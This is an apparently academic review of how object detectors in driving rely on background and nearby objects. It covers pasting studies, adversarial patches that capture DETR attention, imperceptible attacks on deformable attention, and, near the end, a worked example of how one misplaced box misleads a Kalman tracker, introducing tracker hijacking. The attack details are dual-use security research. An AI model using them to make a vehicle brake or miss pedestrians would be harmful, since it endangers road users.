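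Detectors are non-linear, and in the experiments even one hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce a bias. Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for very wide networks of this kind. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of strength and μ, a number that increases with predictivity. μ is about 1.04 for a cue that is right in 85 per cent of cases and about 1.28 for one that is right in 90 per cent, so the less reliable cue has the greater influence once it is about 1.24 times as strong. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it rests on several simplifying assumptions.

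A linear model also has to add up its cues, whereas a detector can learn to require two of them together. Street images contain plenty of empty road, where the detector should return no box. In a linear model, those images would push the weight on road towards zero. A non-linear network can instead learn that a car is a car-like shape with road beneath it. This network would not put boxes on empty road, but it might miss a car in an unusual place. If detectors mostly learn this kind of dependence, changing the background should cause more missed objects than false boxes.

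### How much detectors depend on the background

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, measured how much a detector depends on the background by removing one part of it at a time. They trained a two-stage detector on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which people have labelled every pixel. At an early layer, they set the features to zero wherever the labels indicated road, and counted how many objects the detector no longer found. They repeated this for sky and other kinds of background.

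Removing the road reduced detection much more than removing the sky did, and small vehicles were affected most. For most kinds of object in Cityscapes, detection depended more on the road than on any other background. In KITTI, another collection of driving scenes, it depended most on vegetation. In a simulated version of KITTI, removing any one kind of background made the detector miss at most 3 per cent of the cars. A detector's dependence on background therefore varies with the data.

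Son and colleagues suggest that networks learn the road early because it is simple, uniform and covers the most pixels. This fits the idea of availability, but they did not test the relation statistically. The comparison with the sky is also not quite fair, because the road touches the vehicles while the sky is usually further away. Zeroing the road's features therefore disturbs the area along the vehicles' lower edges. A block of zeros is also unlike anything in the training data, so some of the lost detections may be due to the unfamiliar zeros rather than the missing road.

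On simulated scenes, their Cityscapes detector scored 41.1 for three vehicle classes, while a detector trained in the simulator scored 88.6. They attribute much of the gap to the background, because the features of real and simulated cars were close together. But in the deepest layer they measured, those features were about five times as far apart as the features of cars in the Cityscapes training and validation images. The cars had therefore changed too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the background alone.

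Replacing the background and keeping the objects is a more direct test. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, cut the objects out of Cityscapes images and blended them into backgrounds chosen at random from a collection of 20,000. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the mAP of a ResNet-50 detector fell from 65.4 to 43.1, and that of a smaller EfficientNet-B0 detector fell from 39.9 to 9.2. The objects kept their original pixels, apart from the blending, so the losses come from the new backgrounds and any traces of the cutting and pasting.

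*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) is the most detailed test. It took photographs of single objects from COCO, a collection of everyday images, and moved the objects into scenes from another collection. It scored how well an object fits a scene, from −1 to 1, by comparing how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

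All five detectors tested missed far more objects after the change. Misses rose by 90 per cent for Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, and by 227 per cent for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage model. False positives fell by 33 to 61 per cent. The average precision of a medium-sized YOLO26 stayed at about 93 per cent of its original level across the range of backgrounds, although the model missed roughly 2.6 times as many objects. A developer who looked only at average precision could easily overlook the extra misses.

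Lowering the confidence threshold would recover only some of the lost objects, because in most of these failures the detector had not formed a usable box. Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for any candidate box with an IoU of at least 0.5, whatever its confidence score. In the fifth of cases where object and scene fitted worst, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5 per cent. Where a box still existed, its confidence was only about 3 per cent lower on average.

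These results match the prediction that changed backgrounds cause omissions. Zlotnikov and colleagues chose new backgrounds without any detectable objects, so that every detection would belong to the original object. This made the measurement cleaner but also removed the distractors. At a bus stop, an omission could still lead to target confusion, because the detector would still draw a box around the photograph when it missed the man.

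Detectors showed a similar pattern on unedited photographs, so pasting alone is unlikely to have caused the misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted 36,335 objects in COCO by how well they fitted their scenes. The detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the worst-fitting fifth than in the middle fifth. More surprisingly, they also missed 8 to 23 per cent more in the best-fitting fifth than in the middle one. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations for familiar scenes, such as an object's size or position, and do worse when an object only partly matches them. The groups may also differ in other ways that affect detection. For example, objects in very typical scenes might more often be small or partly hidden, as cars in a traffic jam are.

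The context also includes other objects. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) describes the problem as a mixing of features, in which the network's features for one kind of object come to contain information about another kind that often appears with it. On the road, a bicycle and its rider are a likely example. The background tests cannot measure this well, because an edit that replaces the whole scene removes the neighbouring objects along with the road, and an edit that keeps every object in place still shows the objects together.

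### Changing the training data

If cues always occur together in training, the natural remedy is to add examples in which they don't. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) shows that even a few such examples can greatly improve accuracy. In its version of the bird task, 240 of 4,795 training images showed a bird in front of the wrong background. An ordinary network trained on all the images was 74.9 per cent accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, compared with 33.4 per cent when trained without those 240 images.

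Their method automatically produces the missing combinations of object and background. People mark the object in a few hundred images on a coarse grid, and a small network learns from these to separate object and background in the rest. Another network fills the hole that the object leaves in each background. During training, the software pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background no longer indicates the label. The quality of the filling hardly matters, and even filling the hole with scrambled pixels lowers performance by only about two percentage points. Cutting out the whole object matters much more, because any parts left behind still give information about the label.

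Roder and Schweighofer also tested synthetic images of saloon cars, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, such as a motorway or open country. Each type appeared in some settings during training and in different ones during the test. For the worst combination of vehicle and setting, an ordinary network was right in 9.5 per cent of cases, below the 25 per cent that guessing would give. When the backgrounds in the training images were swapped, the figure was 87.2 per cent. With general-purpose changes to the training images, such as mixing two pictures or altering the colours, it was 2.1 per cent. Making the training images more varied is not enough if they still pair each vehicle with its usual setting.

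But these are classifiers, which only have to name the vehicle in the picture, and their training data linked vehicle and setting much more strongly than real roads do. The gains for detectors are smaller. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO model with about 11,000 altered images, roughly 9 per cent of the total. In some versions the objects had new backgrounds, and in others they were moved, rotated or resized. On ordinary test images, average precision rose by between 1.1 and 2.6 per cent and misses fell by between 8.9 and 21.1 per cent. The models also returned between 22 and 36 per cent more boxes. Some of the extra detections may therefore come from the detector reporting objects more readily in general, which would also produce more false alarms.

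A developer can also hide random parts of the image during training, instead of replacing the background, so that the network has to use whatever remains visible. Son and colleagues (2024) found that this weakened the links between objects and background and raised the score from 63.2 to 64.2 in clear conditions and from 51.2 to 53.6 in artificial fog. But another detector in the same study, also trained without hiding anything, scored 65.5 in clear conditions and 46.3 in fog. The fog scores of the two detectors trained without hiding differ by about twice the gain from hiding, so the gain may be weak evidence for the method.

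A better score under new conditions also does not prove that the detector depends less on the background. Son and colleagues studied ALDI++, a method that adapts a detector to fog using unlabelled foggy images, and found stronger links to the background than in an ordinary detector. Their 2025 results are less clear. On random backgrounds, ALDI++'s score fell by 28 per cent, from 70.1 to 50.7, while the ordinary ResNet-50 detector's score fell by 34 per cent. With objects from foggy images, the losses were 43 and 51 per cent, respectively. By this measure, ALDI++ still depended heavily on the background, but no more than the ordinary detector did.

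### Changing the network, the image or the loss

Son and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the network's max pooling layers. Max pooling replaces each small block of the feature grid, here 3 × 3 positions, with the largest value in the block. At the edge of a car, that value may come from the road, and later layers have no record of where it came from.

An alternative, mask pooling, uses the outlines of the objects. If at least half of a block lies on an object, the layer averages only the positions on the object. Otherwise, it averages only the background positions. With this change, the ResNet-50 detector's score rose from 65.4 to 73.6 on the original Cityscapes images, and from 43.1 to 59.8 on random backgrounds.

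The detector needs the outlines in use as well as in training, and Son and colleagues gave it the true ones. A vehicle doesn't have these, since finding the objects is the detector's job. True outlines also give the network the objects' locations, so part of the gain may come from this extra information and not from the separation of features. When the outlines were about 10 per cent too large or too small, the score on the original images fell to 65.6 or 64.0, which is no real improvement on the ordinary detector. When they were off by about 20 per cent, the score was far worse.

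Enlarging the objects is more practical. In *Saliency Guided Image Warping for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Zheng, Ghosh and Narasimhan (2024) stretch the rows and columns that contain objects in each labelled training image and compress the rest. "Saliency" refers to a map of where the hand-drawn boxes are. The network extracts features from the distorted image, and the software then reverses the distortion so that the features line up with the original boxes. The detector needs no distortion after training, so it runs as fast as before.

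The experiments started with labelled images taken on clear days and a method that adapts the detector to other conditions. For comparison, they also tested enlarging the areas where objects appear on average, regardless of what each image contains. The first three numeric columns show mAP at an IoU of 0.5. The scores for small objects are averages that also include stricter IoU thresholds.

| Test images | Adaptation alone | Average object positions enlarged | Labelled objects enlarged | Small objects: adaptation alone / labelled objects enlarged |
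|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.0 | 48.5 | 51.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Night | 46.4 | 49.4 | 50.1 | 9.5 / 9.8 |
| Rain | 48.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 10.9 / 11.0 |
| Different region (ACDC) | 30.8 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 6.0 / 6.8 |

The overall gains are solid, but at night and in rain, enlarging only the areas where objects appear on average produces most of them. Knowing where the objects are in a particular image helps more in fog and in the different region. Small objects hardly benefit in any condition, which is disappointing because the method is meant to help the network learn from objects with few pixels. The scores also do not show whether the detector relies less on the background or has learned better features from larger objects.

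The San Diego group's detector found more of the relevant traffic lights when errors near those lights counted four times as much in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Such a penalty would not change which cue the two-cue model relies on if every person in the training data shows both cues. Multiplying the loss by four makes every step four times as large, but w₂ still changes three times as much as w₁. At the step size of 0.05 used above, the weights would overshoot and never settle. At a step size of 0.01, they again approach 0.1 and 0.3, but faster than they would without the penalty.

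A penalty is more useful when it applies to examples in which the cues conflict. If the one person in a hundred who shows only the weak cue counts four times as much, halving the remaining error takes about 380 steps instead of 1,500 at the original step size of 0.05. Extra weight would therefore make sense for traffic-light images in which the relevant light is small or off to one side and a larger, irrelevant one is in the middle. Extra weight on all relevant lights signals to the network which lights matter, but it does not remove a misleading cue that most of them share.

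### When context is useful

The background carries useful information about an object, and it may be the best evidence available when the object is small or partly hidden.

Suppose a detector finds a dark shape a few pixels high, and its appearance alone makes it twice as likely to be a car as something else. If nine in ten shapes at that place on a road are cars, the odds become 2 × 9 = 18 to 1, and the probability of a car is about 95 per cent. If the same shape is on a roof, where perhaps one in ten is a car, the odds are 2 to 9 and the probability is 18 per cent. A detector that ignored the surroundings would give 67 per cent in both cases, too low for the road and too high for the roof.

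If a large, clear object's appearance alone makes a car a thousand times more likely than anything else, the odds that it is a car are still about 111 to 1 on the roof. Context should therefore matter a lot for uncertain shapes and very little for obvious ones. A detector that misses a distant car when the road is removed may have been using the road sensibly, but if it also misses a car that fills half the image, it relies on the road too much.

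The 2024 study by Son and colleagues partly fits this distinction, because removing the road hurt detection of small vehicles most. Their mask pooling also made the ResNet-50 detector worse at finding bicycles and motorcycles, even though it had the true outlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, bicycles fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and motorcycles from 0.66 to 0.60, while persons rose from 0.70 to 0.82. They suggest that some classes may depend more on context, which is plausible for bicycles because they are thin and often partly hidden. But the same change improved the EfficientNet-B0 detector on both classes, so the loss is not inevitable.

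Zlotnikov and colleagues' retrained YOLO models did better on both ordinary and altered images, so varying the background does not necessarily reduce the average score. But the average can improve even if a detector gets worse at finding small or hidden objects. To rule this out, a developer would need to compare misses by object size and visibility on ordinary roads before and after retraining.

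Pasting people onto random backgrounds and always labelling them "person" can also make target confusion worse, because it teaches the detector to ignore the background. Only the bus around the woman in the photograph shows that she cannot step into the road. This training could make the man at the kerb easier to detect, but it could also raise the photograph's score.

Developers could add images of printed people and label them as background. This works perfectly in the two-cue model, because a photograph with only the strong cue and the label 0 forces that cue's weight to zero. In a detector, a photograph of a person and a real person share most of their features, so the network can only learn the difference from the surroundings. It would have to ignore the surroundings when deciding whether a car on grass is a car, but use them when deciding whether a face belongs to someone at the kerb.

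## How can one object change how another is detected?

One object can change the box or label a detector gives another, even when the two don't touch. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) first demonstrated this systematically in *The Elephant in the Room*. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places into a photograph of a living room. The detector, a two-stage model that was among the strongest of its time, often missed the elephant and in one position labelled it a chair. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector also missed a cup or a book it had previously found, and in one case it changed another object's label from "chair" to "couch".

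### How often detections change

An elephant in a living room is a contrived example, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also picked pairs of COCO photographs at random and pasted an object from one into the other. To compute their statistics, they moved the pasted object across each of 29 images in five-pixel steps and ran the detector at every position. They then matched the new boxes to the original ones, allowing for the pasted object's own box, and counted a placement as affected if the overlap fell below a threshold. The table gives the percentage of affected placements.

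| Placements included | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers nothing | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

Detections of the original objects changed at 20.6 per cent of placements when the IoU threshold was 0.5, but at only 4.5 per cent of the placements where the pasted object covered nothing. Much of the effect is therefore ordinary occlusion, and 4.5 per cent is the better estimate of how often one object disturbs another from a distance. The figures for a threshold of 0.99 are higher but less informative, because they include tiny shifts. A box 100 pixels wide that moves sideways by one pixel has an IoU of 99/101, or 0.98, with the old box, so the placement counts as affected.

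The paper's text applies the threshold to an average over all objects in the image, but the table's caption applies it to each pair of boxes, so it is not entirely clear which was used. If it was the average, an image with five objects could lose two of them, score 0.6 and still count as unaffected at a threshold of 0.5. The true share of placements at which at least one object changed would then be higher than 4.5 per cent. The effective sample is also small, because placements five pixels apart in the same image produce nearly identical pictures.

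Errors continued when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects within a single image, so that the pasted object at least belonged to the scene. They did this to address the objection that no detector can be ready for every odd pairing of objects. For instance, the detector labelled a cow's foot a remote control when it was near a television. In a preliminary test of Google's text recognition, a keyboard pasted far from a sign changed the reading of the sign from "dog bi" to "La Cop". They give no rates for either test.

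Wang and Su (2019) ran a much larger test in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, covering eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Their software chose objects similar to those already in an image, resized them to match, and inserted them near existing objects without covering any of them. They counted an image as an error if the detector lost any of the original objects or reported a new one elsewhere. In one street scene, the detector no longer reported a cyclist and several cars after the software added a vehicle.

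Wang and Su report errors in 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1 per cent. In some of these images, the software had moved an object that had already caused an error, and the totals appear to include such moves only when they caused another error. Without these images, the rate is 28,959 of 282,820, or 10.2 per cent. The detectors found about seven objects per image, so if a typical error involved one object, the detection of any given object changed in at most about 1.5 per cent of insertions. That rate is low for a single image, but a busy street contains many objects and a car processes many images per second.

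Distance also affects the error rate. In a smaller trial, inserting a bird at random positions caused errors in 9.8 per cent of images, compared with 17 per cent when the bird was close to an existing object. In a manual check of about 800 images, Wang and Su found only missing objects and boxes on empty regions, with no wrong labels or badly placed boxes. Missing objects were the more common error. Some of these may be less serious than they sound, because an object counts as missing even if its score only drops from just above the confidence threshold to just below it.

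### Are the pasted edges to blame?

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out a weakness in both experiments. A cut-out object has abrupt edges of a kind that may never have appeared in the detector's training data, so the edges might disrupt the detection of neighbouring objects more than the object itself does.

Detectors do respond to such edges. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted white ovals into 179 street images and prompted Grounding DINO for an "object on the street". The model drew a box around the oval in 175 of them. These detections are not entirely mistakes, since a white oval on a road is arguably an object, but they show how readily the model detects a pasted region even when it resembles nothing in particular.

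More realistic editing seems to cause less disturbance. *MObI* (2025) describes a generative model that redraws objects in driving scenes to match the camera image and the laser scan. After the model reinserted 372 objects, the BEVFusion detector scored almost the same on the scenes as before, and in an illustrated example the boxes around the untouched objects hardly moved. But this is a mild test, because each object was put back into a scene that already had one, so the detector didn't face a new combination of objects.

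*ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserted pedestrians and cars into the paths of vehicles in more than 51,000 driving samples. An off-the-shelf detector found 99.3 per cent of the visible inserted objects, which suggests that recent detectors can usually find an object even if it looks composited. This figure does not include detection of the objects around the inserted ones.

Removing an object from an image avoids the problem of pasting in a cut-out from another one. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, erased one object at a time and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. They tested a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Erasing a car noticeably changed the segmentation of the road in 21 per cent of cases and of the sidewalk in 22 per cent, sometimes far from where the car had been.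 The filled-in patches probably did not cause these changes, because they should have had a similar effect whatever kind of object was erased, and most classes depended on a few specific others.

Shetty and colleagues also compared unedited photographs. The network's IoU for roads was 0.86 in images with a car and 0.68 in images without one. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 and 0.40. Photographs without cars may be harder for other reasons, such as unusual paths or rural roads. But retraining on images with objects erased raised the scores on images without cars to 0.72 for roads and 0.46 for sidewalks, which is consistent with the network having used cars to distinguish roads from sidewalks.

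Unnatural edges probably inflate the rates in the pasting experiments, but they can't explain the results with erased objects and unedited photographs. The size of the effect in today's detectors is less certain, because the rates of 4.5 and 10.2 per cent come from models published by 2019, and newer tests mostly measure whether a detector finds the inserted object, not how that object affects the detection of its neighbours.

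### Features from outside the object

Rosenfeld and colleagues think the root cause of most of these errors is that the features the detector uses to classify an object also contain information from whatever is near it. They call this feature interference.

One object can change how another is detected because the features a detector computes at one position also depend on nearby positions. In a convolutional network, a 3 × 3 filter mixes in features from one position to each side, and ten such layers in a row extend this to ten positions. Detectors also shrink the grid of features between layers. Once the grid has shrunk by a factor of 32, a 3 × 3 filter spans 96 pixels of the original image, not counting what earlier layers have mixed in. The features at the position of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide therefore also include information about the bus behind him.

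The second step occurs in two-stage detectors, which classify regions. To score a candidate box, the detector divides it into a small grid and typically keeps only the largest feature value in each cell. This resembles the max pooling that lets the road replace the edge of a car. Because a person does not fill a rectangular box, the box around the man at the kerb can include the edge of the bus, and a strong value from that edge can replace the man's.

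In an experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the one-stage detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. They first blacked out everything outside the cat's bounding box, and the label remained "zebra". When they also blacked out every pixel inside the box that was not part of the cat, the label became "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". The cat's own pixels never changed, so the label depended on the pixels around it, both inside and outside the box. This is only one image, and black or noisy surroundings are as unnatural as pasted edges, so the test shows that interference can happen but not how often.

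Newer networks still mix features from an object's surroundings into those of the object itself. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested ten current vision networks on image retrieval, where the task was to find other images of the same kind of object. When researchers removed everything around the object, the networks lost between 4 and 52 times as many correct matches as they gained. In one case, a bench was matched to an aeroplane. The networks kept only 4 to 33 per cent of their original performance on the smallest third of objects, compared with 47 to 98 per cent on the largest third. Retrieval is a different task from detection, but many detectors start from similar networks. Distant pedestrians are also small in the image, so their features are among those that depend most on what is next to them.

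### Chain effects when duplicates are removed

Feature interference weakens with distance, yet some changes in the pasting experiments occurred far from the pasted object. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that duplicate removal could spread a change across the image. They did not test this, but the way duplicate removal works makes it possible.

Suppose four people are queuing at a bus stop. Each person's box is 40 pixels wide and offset by 20 pixels from the next, so neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.33 and other pairs don't overlap. Non-maximum suppression deletes any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box it has kept is above 0.3. In the second column of numbers, an object beside the first person has lowered that person's score and changed nothing else.

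| Person in the queue | Score before | Result | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | Kept | 0.75 | Deleted |
| Second | 0.80 | Deleted | 0.80 | Kept |
| Third | 0.70 | Kept | 0.70 | Deleted |
| Fourth | 0.60 | Deleted | 0.60 | Kept |

Before the change, the first person's box has the highest score and removes the second. The third box therefore remains and removes the fourth. After the change, the second person's box has the highest score and removes both the first and the third, so the fourth remains. The detector now reports the second and fourth people instead of the first and third, although only one of the four scores changed. If the third person in the queue is about to step into the road, an object next to the first person has caused the detector to omit a pedestrian 40 pixels away.

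A chain like this needs an unbroken row of overlapping boxes of the same class. It can run along a queue or a line of parked cars but not across an empty road. It also can't occur in DETR or in the default output of YOLO26, because neither uses non-maximum suppression. In DETR, one object can influence another only inside the network, where attention provides a direct path.

### Competition for attention

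In an attention layer, each position of the feature grid, or token, produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. A token's query and another token's key together determine how much of the second token's value goes to the first. With Q, K and V for the lists of queries, keys and values and d for the length of a query or key, the standard formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

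The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of query and key, which is high if the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … that one query has with all the keys into weights:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

Each query's attention weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The exponential function turns a moderate lead in score into a very large lead in weight.

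If 1,000 tokens have equal scores, each receives 0.1 per cent of the weight. If one token's score rises by 3, its weight increases to about 2 per cent, which hardly affects the others. A rise of 7 multiplies its exponential by about 1,097, so its weight becomes 1,097 / (1,097 + 999), or about 52 per cent. With a rise of 10, its weight is about 96 per cent, and the other 999 tokens share the remaining 4 per cent.

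If this happens for one query, one position in the image receives misleading information. If the same token's score rises for all queries, every position receives mostly that token's value. The network adds this value to the features each position already has, so those features remain, but the layer no longer gives the positions showing the man at the kerb information about his legs or the pavement beneath him. This is attention capture, and the object that causes it can be anywhere in the image.

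### Why training leaves attention open to capture

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) mainly ask when changing one token can draw attention to it from nearly all queries. They began with artificial tokens and measured the smallest change that gave one key at least 99 per cent of the attention weight for more than 95 per cent of the queries. Three conditions made the necessary change smaller: long query and key vectors, inputs whose average is far from zero, and large projection weights, which are the learned matrices that turn a token into its query and key.

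In their artificial setting, a short calculation shows why. Let each component of the tokens have the average μ, and let the projections multiply the tokens by w, with opposite signs for queries and keys. If every component of one token shifts by ε in the unfavourable direction, its score with an average query rises by

√d × w² × μ × ε

For d = 64 and w = μ = 1, this is 8ε, so the rise of 7 in the example above requires a shift of 0.875. If w is 2, a shift of 0.22 is enough. If μ is 0, the average rise is zero, because the shift brings the key closer to some queries and further from others. When inputs are off-centre, the queries and keys form two clusters that are far apart. All the queries then lie in much the same direction from any key, so a key that moves towards them gains weight with all of them.

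Trained networks tend to meet all three conditions. Their vectors are long by design, and their normalisation layers can shift the inputs away from zero. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the size of the projection weights as the largest factor by which the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector. In DETR's encoder, this factor was between 1.25 and 1.29 before training and between 8 and 50 afterwards. Training therefore creates much of the weakness, presumably because attention is meant to concentrate on a few relevant positions and large weights allow it to do so.

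They then tested four versions of DETR on 100 COCO images. Each image had a 64 × 64 pixel adversarial patch near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64 per cent of the picture. They left out any box that lay mostly on the patch, so the scores reflect objects elsewhere. The versions differ in the convolutional network before the transformer and in how fine its grid is.

| Version of DETR | mAP without patch | With patch | With patch, one token restored |
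|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 21.0 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 7.3 | 52.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 |

Only one version's score fell below 3, the figure the experiment is known for, and the ResNet-50 version kept two-fifths of its score. Patch size also mattered. At 48 × 48 pixels, the ResNet-101 version still scored 9.8 and the ResNet-50 version 34.9.

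The last column of the table is the best evidence for capture. Lovisotto and colleagues left the patch in the image but replaced a single token, out of at least 625, with the one from the clean image. Most of the lost detections came back. When they did the same with patches that had not been optimised to attract attention, the scores barely recovered, rising only from 31.8 to 33.4 in the ResNet-101 version, for example. So in the main experiment, one token caused nearly all the damage to objects across the image.

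The patches were designed to make the detector return no detections, so the results concern missed objects rather than mislabeled ones. The experimenters also had full access to the network and inserted the patches digitally. Physical tests are needed to show whether similar patterns work on a real road, where distance, angle and light vary.

### Newer attention designs

Many later detectors in the DETR family use deformable attention. Each token uses its own features to predict a few points in the image, often four per attention head and grid, and a weight for each point. It then reads only the values at those points, without comparing its query with every key. A distant object therefore can't attract attention merely by having a key that matches many queries.

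This blocks the simple form of capture. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023), patches that were effective against ordinary attention did little to Deformable DETR, even when they were larger. But the predicted points can themselves be attacked. Alam and colleagues optimised patches that redirected the points of other tokens towards a chosen place in the image, and average precision fell to zero with patches covering less than 1 per cent of the image. They tested on only 40 images and had full access to the model.

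Adversarial patches visible to only some of the cameras also disrupted the combined output of a system that uses seven cameras to locate pedestrians, because tokens from one camera can draw information from points in the images of all the others. Cars often combine several cameras too. If they use this kind of attention, a distractor visible only to a side camera could affect what the system detects in front.

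Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, disrupted deformable attention without a patch. They changed every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice, and chose the changes to disturb the attention weights of tokens on detected objects. With a large Swin transformer as its backbone, DINO, a successor to Deformable DETR, fell from 56.8 to 1.4 mAP. A version with more than a billion parameters fell from 62.1 to 11.6, so the larger, more accurate model was still vulnerable.

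This attack changes the whole image, so it doesn't show that a single object could have the same effect. The change also passes through the network's earlier layers and may damage their features as well as the attention weights, and the experiment includes no test comparable to restoring one token. Together, the two studies suggest that deformable attention makes it harder for one ordinary object to dominate the image but does not make the detector robust.

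### Capture without an adversary

The attention experiments above all used changes that an algorithm had optimised against the network. On most roads, nobody is doing this, so it matters whether an ordinary object can have the same effect.

Random changes to an image apparently have little effect on detection. When Jayasundara and colleagues added random noise of the same strength as their attack, DINO's score fell from 56.8 to 56.2 mAP and DETR's from 42.1 to 39.9. Optimised changes of that strength did far more harm, even when they were computed on a different network. Those computed on DETR cut the ResNet-50 version of DINO from 49.2 to 12.2 mAP. An ordinary bus or billboard is neither optimised nor random, but it changes the pixels far more than the attack did, and it may contain patterns that training has taught the network to favour, such as a sharp face.

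Milder competition can occur without an adversary. Suppose that, for a query on the man at the kerb, four of the 1,000 tokens lie on him and score 5 above the background. Together they get about 37 per cent of the attention weight. The bus then pulls up, and four tokens on the photograph of the woman score 6 above the background. The man's share drops to about 19 per cent, and the photograph gets about 50 per cent. In this example, a lead of 1 in score is enough to halve the target's share. With real images the scores might be closer together or further apart, and a detector with several layers and attention heads may compensate.

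In the pasting experiments, which also had no adversary, one object changed how others were detected. The experiments mostly used convolutional detectors, so they are evidence of interference in general, not of attention capture. *PaniCar* (2025) documents a disturbance that occurs naturally on roads. When an emergency vehicle's lights are flashing, the confidence of all four detectors tested swings widely and sometimes drops below a reasonable threshold. This effect is on the score of the vehicle carrying the lights, not on another object, and the study attributes it to the flare changing the vehicle's colours in the image.

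None of these experiments measured whether an unaltered object captures attention in a street scene. The single-token test would be a good way to find out. Researchers could find images where a detector misses a pedestrian near a conspicuous object, replace only that object's tokens with tokens from the same scene without the object, and check whether the detector then finds the pedestrian.

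## Can someone make a vehicle track or brake for the wrong thing?

One wrong bounding box in one image is usually not enough to make a car brake or keep driving when it shouldn't, because the planner uses tracks, which combine the boxes from many images. The tracker filters out most errors that last only an image or two, but under some conditions it prolongs a brief error, and several attacks exploit this.

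### How a tracker follows an object

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe the most common design for a multi-object tracker, which goes through four steps whenever a new image arrives:

1. It predicts where each object should be now by moving it forward at its stored velocity.
2. It compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes, usually by IoU, and chooses the pairing with the best total. It rejects pairs that overlap too little.
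3. It corrects each track's position and velocity using the box it has matched.
4. It starts a track for a new object only after several detections in a row, and deletes a track only after a long run of images without a match.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, does the predicting and correcting. In one direction, with velocity in pixels per image, the calculation is

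predicted position = old position + old velocity

error = position of the new box − predicted position

new position = predicted position + a × error

new velocity = old velocity + b × error

The values of a and b depend largely on the detector noise assumed in the filter. Higher values make the track follow the boxes more closely and rely less on its own predictions.

Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to start a track after 0.2 seconds of detections and to delete it after two seconds without any, or 6 and 60 images at 30 images per second. The delay before starting a track filters out false boxes, and the delay before deleting it preserves a pedestrian's track while a parked van hides him.

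### One misplaced box, step by step

Suppose the man at the kerb stands still and his box is 40 pixels wide. The tracker gives heavy weight to its detector's output, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, and accepts a match if the IoU is at least 0.3. In image 1, the detector puts the man's box 20 pixels too far to the right. From image 2 onwards, the detector's box is correct again.

| Image | Detector's box | Track's predicted position | IoU | Result |
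|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.33 | Match: position becomes 16, velocity becomes 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 28 | 0.18 | No match: the track continues at 12 pixels per image |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 0 | No match |
| 7 | 0 | 88 | 0 | The man gets a new track after six correct detections |
| 61 | 0 | 736 | 0 | The tracker deletes the old track after 60 images without a match |

A single detector mistake makes the tracker report a moving person for two seconds. If the man is 1.7 metres tall and his box is 100 pixels high, a shift of 12 pixels per image is about 6 metres per second, so he appears to be running. If he appears to run into the road, the car may brake hard although nobody is there. If he appears to run away from it, the planner has no track where he is standing until image 7. At 40 km/h, the car covers about 2 metres in that time, which is rarely enough to cause a collision by itself, but it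 covers 22 metres while the false track lasts.

A tracker that gives less weight to each new detection recovers. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.17, its predicted position in image 2 is only about 13 pixels off. The predicted box still overlaps the man's real box with an IoU of 0.5, so the tracker matches the two and corrects its estimate. An attacker would have to mislead this tracker for several images.

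### Attacks that pull a track off its object

An attack called tracker hijacking can make an object beside the road appear to move into the car's path, so the car stops for no reason. It can also make an object in the car's path appear to move away, so the car doesn't stop.

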